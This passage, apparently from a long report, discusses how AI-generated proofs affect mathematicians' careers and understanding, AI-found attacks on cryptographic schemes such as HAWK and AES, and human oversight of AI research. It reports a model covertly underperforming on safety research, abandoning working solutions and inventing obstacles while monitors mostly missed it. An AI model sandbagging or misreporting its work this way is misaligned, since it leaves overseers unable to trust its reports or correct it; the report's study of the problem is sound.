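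Students can still learn by working on problems that AI can solve, just as they have always learned from exercises that other people solved long ago. The first respondent recommends that supervisors give students problems that a model could finish in an hour. But a student may not be able to publish the answer to such a problem, while others are using AI to publish more. A doctoral student who avoids AI in order to learn said in the survey that classmates who use it have more papers and may look better to employers.

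In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that mathematicians have long rewarded the wrong things. He says that under their unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit, explaining counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds", to show that this is only a slight exaggeration.

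His own career is an example. In a preprint on Garside theory, a small branch of algebra, he found a new set of definitions that let him prove his main theorem in only a few pages. He never submitted the preprint to a journal. Other mathematicians valued the definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book, but he made his name with another paper, which used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture.

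Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, without writing out a proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that claiming the result destroyed anyone's incentive to write it up. OpenAI's October release could have the same effect on 372 problems. Its manuscripts do contain proofs, but someone who writes a better one can no longer claim to have solved the problem first.

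### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that hasty code causes later. Cohn applies it to AI-generated mathematics in the title of his essay. He says it can take a "shockingly large amount of work" to write up a discovery in a form that others can use, and that the community must then put enormous effort into absorbing it. Without that effort, the discovery is of little use to others. Even if Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is right, it has had little impact because so few people understand it.

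Cohn describes open problems as part of an exchange. A mathematician who publishes a list of them gives others useful directions, and whoever solves one helps the community understand the solution and poses new problems in return. He had tried for years to solve the sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska solved. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her proof opened up many lines of work he could join. An AI company that publishes a proof nobody can follow leaves mathematicians with one less open problem and gives them little understanding or new work in return.

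Work of this kind has already left one survey respondent's project stuck for several weeks. The main theorem of a closely related, fully AI-generated paper was impossible to understand, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. A formal certificate would have settled whether the theorem was true, but the respondent needed to know what the theorem meant and how it affected the project.

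Mathematicians do not always have to clear this debt, because nobody has to understand a theorem that is never needed. AI may also reduce the work of writing up proofs, as it did when Anthropic's team shortened the Riemann proof. But people still have to learn the mathematics, and if fewer join the field, each will have more to learn.

### Two reasons for optimism

Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, expects the profession to change but survive. He argues that AI has so far solved problems by persistently combining known techniques, so mathematicians can use it to attack harder problems that need new ideas. They can also think about bigger questions, because they choose which problems matter. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who in 1853 offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for his qualifying lecture for a teaching position. Gauss reportedly chose the one for which Riemann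 was least prepared. The lecture changed geometry and, decades later, was essential to Einstein's general relativity. Avigad says no system of training by rewards could have recognized the value of Riemann's choices, because the benefits were too diffuse and came too late.

The first part of this argument may not last. Avigad's essay appeared the day before the October release and seven weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he already allowed that AI might soon have such insights. His example of Riemann also raises a problem for young mathematicians, because a hiring committee cannot wait decades to see whether a candidate's ideas turn out to be fruitful. Riemann had Gauss to judge his work, but most committees have no one as capable.

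András Juhász wants to protect understanding but not unsolved problems. In his essay Proofs and Prompts, he asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but prefer to run the experiments themselves because they would learn more. He argues that keeping AI away from mathematical problems harms the public if those problems matter to it, and that working on them is hard to justify if they don't. He adds that most solved problems lead to deeper questions.

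The comparison with medicine is a good argument against a ban, but patients can benefit from a cure without understanding it, whereas many theorems are useful mainly to people who understand them. Juhász is probably right that students can practise on solved problems instead of unsolved ones, but they need time and money to do so. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) warns that if society funded whoever or whatever produced the most mathematical truth, the money could go to machines. Aougab thinks people can't achieve any of the goals of mathematics unless they have the opportunity to study it.

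### AI as a tutor

AI could help supply new experts by making it quicker to become one. One survey respondent said they can read papers much faster because AI answers most of their questions immediately, so they don't have to wait for the next meeting with their supervisor. Dana Moshkovitz used AI in a similar way to identify the central idea in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, although she already knew the subject very well.

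Other respondents found drawbacks to the help. One has AI explain papers step by step and says that each time makes it harder to go back to working things out alone. Another rarely gets stuck any more but has missed some obvious observations because the model didn't suggest them. This respondent finds it hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when the model has already offered five. Some professors also send students to AI when they ask for advice, so those students lose a human mentor.

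Cohn says nobody can learn anything deeply by passively absorbing it from a teacher, a personal tutor, a book or a video, and that students have to question the facts and reconstruct them for themselves. This seems right, but a good AI tutor could still help by setting problems, looking for mistakes in the student's attempts and giving small hints without revealing the answer. Getting students to use it that way is harder, because they need publications and the same program will write the whole proof for them.

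The survey can't show whether students learn more with AI, because people are poor judges of how well they understand something. A department could find out by giving the same oral examination to students who had learned a topic with AI and students who had learned it without AI. If AI did shorten training, the field could recover from a shortage faster, but it would still need enough jobs to keep the people it trained.

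### Paying people to explain

If machines prove most theorems, mathematicians could earn credit for explaining them. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", which centres on who proved what first. They propose that departments judge candidates by their talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, rather than by papers alone. The Harvard summit made similar recommendations on hiring. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician quoted in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), also wants to give more weight to clear explanation, community building and opening new directions.

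Many young mathematicians do not want a career centred on "proof digestion", such as giving talks and writing surveys. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still pursue mathematics if this became its main creative task, and DeepTech reports that more than half said no. Yet when respondents picked their favourite aspects of mathematics, understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty came ahead of solving problems. The two answers are compatible if people gain much of their understanding by finding proofs, as several respondents said they do. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross safely without touching the rock in the valley below.

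Respondents also doubted that anyone would pay for digestion on a large scale, and one thought people with permanent jobs were leading the discussion. The $15 million Simons Foundation programme shows that some funding exists, but a commenter on Tao's blog, cited by DeepTech, calculated that it would support only a few dozen two-year postdocs. Most of the money is going to checking AI results and learning tools rather than to lasting jobs.

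Explanations are also harder to judge than theorems. A committee can often rely on referees to say whether a theorem is new and correct, even if none of its members work in the area. An explanation that helps a specialist may be useless to a student. A polished survey article is poor evidence of understanding now that AI can help write one. One respondent suggests that journals refuse any paper whose author cannot submit a video lecture explaining it, but an author could read out a script that a model wrote.

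Live questions are a better test, and they may take less time than one would expect. If three experts each spent two hours hearing a candidate's talk and asking questions, examining 1,960 new graduates would take 11,760 hours, compared with 14,880 hours to check OpenAI's 372 October families once at 40 hours each. However, the examiners would have to share their reports, because the total would multiply if every department examined every applicant separately. They would also have to avoid mistaking confidence or fluent English for understanding, a mistake that is easier to make in a conversation than when reading a proof.

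## Cryptography and AI research: human control when results are put to use

A correct theorem can go unread without harming anyone, but in cryptography and AI research, people act on results soon after they appear, and a misunderstanding can hurt people who have never heard of the work.

People control a field if they can choose its questions, judge its claims, find and reverse its errors, and decide how to use its results. They may have only some of these abilities. For example, mathematicians can, given enough time, judge the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, but they had no say in which problems the company gave its model.

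### Losing control a little at a time

A field could lose all four abilities without anyone deciding to give them up. A funding agency might ask a model to suggest projects and have a committee choose among them. If the suggestions are good, the committee will probably change fewer of them each year, until it approves the whole list without discussion. Each year's choice would save time and look reasonable, but the agency would end up funding the questions models tend to suggest, and a neglected problem such as a rare disease could drop off the list unnoticed.

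Referees could lose the ability to judge claims in a similar way. An overworked referee first uses AI to look for errors, and later reads only the papers the AI flags. Referees who stop reading the other papers get out of practice, and newcomers never learn how to judge claims. If a company then exaggerates how safe its product is, there may be nobody outside the company who knows enough to contradict it.

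Errors get harder to reverse as more people rely on the work that contains them. An engineer may fix a flaw in one program within a day. If ten thousand programs share the flawed component, replacing it everywhere can take years, and attackers can exploit the flaw during that time.

A bank that uses AI to recommend which loans to refuse can have a person approve each refusal. If that person has to approve 200 an hour, they have 18 seconds for each, which is not enough time to disagree with anything complicated. Officially a person still decides, but the bank refuses loans for reasons that nobody has considered. All four abilities also depend on having enough experts, so a long decline in the number of newcomers would weaken them all.

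### How long defenders have

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest systems of this kind, a website publishes the product of two secret primes. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from the product is slower. Nobody has publicly factored a well-made 2048-bit RSA key, which is about 617 digits long.

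In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two more efficient attacks on older 1024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that one makes it easier to forge signatures and the other makes it easier to factor keys, while 2048-bit keys remain secure. Defenders could immediately switch to longer keys, as most had done years earlier.

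Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company published in July. The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find and check an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key length.

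A new attack on the smallest version of HAWK cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A computer that finishes the new attack in three hours would need about 23,000 years for the old one. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Nobody had deployed it, so no systems needed repair.

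The second attack was on AES, the cipher that protects a large share of web traffic. The usual version scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. Claude's attack on 7 rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack. But the attacker would have to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

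Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack can't be run, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. At those rates, the model would produce 52 such results a year and the pair could check about 12. Specialists would probably have been faster, since the two researchers were not cryptographers, but Anthropic expects that people will soon struggle to keep up in academic cryptography.

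*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, suits autonomous AI especially well because code can verify an attack immediately. Code can do this only for attacks that are practical to run. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that for other attacks, a Lean proof can help, but experts often still have to check how the theorem is stated.

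Running code also cannot confirm that a cipher is secure. At first Claude gave up on AES and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". It found the new attack only after a researcher told it several times to look for something new. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the failed search would have looked like evidence that nobody could improve on the old attack.

On 2 December, three US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The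 companies had planned to adopt these standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Defenders need more time than it takes to replace a cipher because, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. The old cipher must remain unbroken until the last secret sent with it no longer matters. The table assumes that data must stay secret for ten years.

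| Systems | Deadline for replacing old encryption | Old encryption must hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | Mid-2027 | Mid-2037 |
| High-value systems under the US order of June 2026 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Remaining US agency systems | 2035 | 2045 |

Signatures are less of a problem than encryption, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the old key. Replacing a cipher protects future messages but not those an adversary has already recorded. If an adversary recorded a message in 2029 that must stay secret for ten years, and someone learns to break the cipher in 2035, defenders can do nothing to protect it. The mistake of using that cipher became irreversible when the message was recorded, years before defenders knew the cipher could be broken.

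Nobody knows how soon such attacks will become practical, and AI may bring them closer even without finding a new weakness. Quantum computers large enough to break RSA do not exist yet, but researchers can already design the calculation for them. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a design for breaking 2048-bit keys that, by one measure, needs 70% fewer resources than a 2025 design. That measure is the number of qubits, the units of quantum memory, multiplied by the number of resource-intensive basic operations. GPT-6 Astra generated the main improvements.

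### Fourteen days with a lattice attack

Defenders who move quickly also have to trust the replacement. Several of NIST's new standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November, Anthropic showed some outside cryptographers a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Two weeks later the cryptographers, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

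Anthropic's attack matters because the number of operations it needs grows like n to the power log₂ n, which is slower than 2ⁿ. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises n to the power log₂ n only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. However, the attack's number of operations starts so high that even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is much worse than older attacks that are already impractical.

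CIRG therefore recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing software so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Being able to replace a scheme quickly is probably more important for human control, because people can more safely make a choice they don't yet fully understand if they can easily reverse it.

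The group used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so outside experts already rely partly on AI to judge what AI has found. They could still reach a clear verdict in 14 days because Anthropic had shown them the work. Fourteen days was fast enough because the attack was so far from practical.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery for the weaknesses confirmed on 5 December. Less than a week earlier, CIRG had urged AI labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. The mathematicians' voluntary rules for releasing AI results include similar requests for openness. But publishing the method for a practical attack would help criminals before defenders could replace the cipher, so some secrecy seems justified.

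Secrecy can also let rumours spread. When CIRG was formed, Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break, but the rumours continued. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was "intensively reviewing" claims that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Anyone who could do that could prove it without revealing the method by factoring a public challenge number, but nobody has done so.

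On 3 December, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms. The joint statement two days later is compatible with this, since a weakness may be far from a working attack. Outsiders cannot tell how far, and their best evidence is that both companies brought their own migration forward by years. The companies could provide better evidence by letting a group like CIRG study the weaknesses and publish only its estimate of the danger.

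### Research without a proof checker

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate was based partly on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

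The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, but the model instead carried on without telling anyone. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company never found the exact cause.

Nobody could have detected this gap from one task, because the model failed most items of both kinds. If the items were independent, a tester would need about 500 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number would be higher. The tester would also have to suspect which difference between items mattered, since comparing easy and hard tasks would not have revealed the gap.

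A proof assistant cannot detect withheld effort either, because a model that deliberately fails to prove a theorem looks the same as one that can't prove it. Mathematicians then lack a proof but don't believe anything false. In safety research, however, people may ask one model to search another for dangerous behaviour and treat an empty report as a sign that the second model is safe. Claude's first answer on AES was a harmless example of a misleading empty report.

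Positive results are also harder to check than proofs. Suppose a model's experiments appear to show that a new training method makes AI systems more honest. Researchers have to ask whether the test measures honesty, whether the comparison was fair, and whether the effect would recur in a second training run or a larger model. They have nothing like Lean's kernel to check the reasoning for them, so they have to judge the reasoning and the meaning of the result together, and repeating an experiment may cost as much as doing it the first time.

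A company may also use the method to train its next model before anyone has repeated the experiment. If that model helps with research, a mistake in its training could affect work that seems unrelated to the original experiment.

Scientists in other fields face a similar backlog. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

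These are the scientists' own impressions. An untested hypothesis does no harm until someone acts on it, but with a longer backlog, someone has to choose which hypotheses to test first. If scientists let a model rank them and start at the top, they give up part of their ability to choose questions.

### A fusion plant nobody understands

The computer scientist Amit Sahai thinks people should understand important discoveries before building on them. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power plant on principles no human had thought of. The plant would produce a terawatt, about as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors, and robots are ready to build it. Before anyone approved the plant, he would want communities of people to understand why it works and why they should believe it is safe.

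A mathematical proof of safety would not be enough for him, because a theorem holds only within a model. Someone could prove that the walls will survive if certain equations describe the fuel and the materials, but people would still have to judge the evidence for those equations. Fetzer made much the same point about programs and hardware.

Sahai proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people who could study such breakthroughs. Research groups would spend a term or a year on each set of ideas, with help from AI. He expects this to take many more people than mathematics has now, because AI can't remove the biological limits on how fast a person learns. He doesn't want people to repeat work that AI does more reliably, and he accepts that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision.

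Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that people can safely drive faster than they can run, but not faster than they can steer. He wants a human expert in charge at every point where AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water. There would be far more of these points than experts. He concludes that AI companies will have to slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, or disasters will force them to.

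Loh's requirement is easier to meet in some ways, because a driver can steer without knowing how the engine works. It suits systems that people can watch and correct as they run. Sahai's approach suits the fusion plant better, because the first serious failure might be too large to correct. How much people need to understand in advance therefore depends largely on whether they could correct a failure later.

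Loh supports his argument by observing that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. This is weak evidence, because no species had deliberately built another before. He also takes seriously some economists who think mathematicians should adapt. One of them, Joshua Gans, described the mathematicians' complaint as "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field".

Gans has a point, because the public has no obvious reason to protect mathematicians' status. Loh answers that professions should publicly commit to helping humanity flourish, and should keep control in order to serve everyone. By that standard, experts would have to show that their control protects other people. Cryptographers could show this fairly easily, while specialists in many areas of pure mathematics would find it harder.

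### Trials, licences and competition

People already rely on many things that few of them understand. Few airline passengers could explain how engineers certify a wing, but some engineers can. Aspirin is a harder case for Sahai, because doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone could explain how it works. Those doctors had seen its effects on a great many patients, and a patient who reacted badly could stop taking it.

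Sahai partly answers this objection by saying that engineers don't have decades of experience with a radically new design. But they could gain some experience by building a small version of the fusion plant first, and most decisions would be less all-or-nothing than his terawatt example suggests. His argument is strongest where a small trial can't reveal the danger, or where nobody can undo the damage, as with secrets that an adversary has already recorded.

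Waiting to understand a result can also be riskier than acting on it. A company that hears of a possible weakness in its encryption might sensibly switch to another scheme before anyone has explained the weakness. It would still need someone who understood the new scheme well enough to know that it was no worse.

Competition is a more serious problem for both Sahai and Loh. Suppose a company would earn an extra $1 billion by launching a product a year before its rivals, but skipping a year of study adds a 2% chance of an accident that causes $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $4 billion. If the company is worth $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.2 billion. Skipping the study therefore benefits the company at a net loss to society.

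A careful company can't solve this alone, because a less careful one will take its customers. A government could require every company to have a licence, or insurance for the full damage, before it launches. Insurance that cost the expected $4 billion would remove the financial reason to skip the study. Countries already license nuclear plants, so nobody could build Sahai's plant just by being first. Most AI research requires no such licence, and AI companies also face rivals in other countries.

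Anthropic and OpenAI give competition as a reason to continue their cryptographic research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is persuasive as a reason to look for weaknesses, because they exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and finding them early gives defenders time to respond. It is weaker as a reason to deploy a new AI system that nobody understands, because building that system creates a new risk.

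Loh expects disasters to force companies to slow down if they don't do so voluntarily. This may work for failures that everyone can see and trace to their cause. But a model that does poor safety research causes no obvious accident, so a company might never learn that it needed more people to check the work.

### How fast institutions can move

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast AI has effects will depend more on people and organizations than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence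 against AI risks.

The move to post-quantum cryptography fits their argument well. NIST published its first standards in 2024, but US agencies have until 2035 to finish adopting them. Slow institutions can give people time to understand a new technology before it spreads, but when the technology is an attack, the delay helps the attacker, who doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. Institutions also seem to slow adoption less inside AI companies, since Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

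Some mathematicians think the danger is much greater. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Ben Green (2026) responds to people who suspect that the warnings are only company hype. He says that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing and should be very worried. Tao supports the letter but was ineligible to sign it because he has collaborated with the AI industry.

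The fellows are well placed to judge how fast mathematics is progressing, but that does not make them experts on whether AI could escape human control. Kapoor and colleagues say AI does best on checkable tasks such as proofs, so a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be bad at running a company or winning an election. But many attacks on ciphers are checkable too, so a model that is bad at open-ended work could still do great damage to banks and hospitals that are years away from replacing their encryption.
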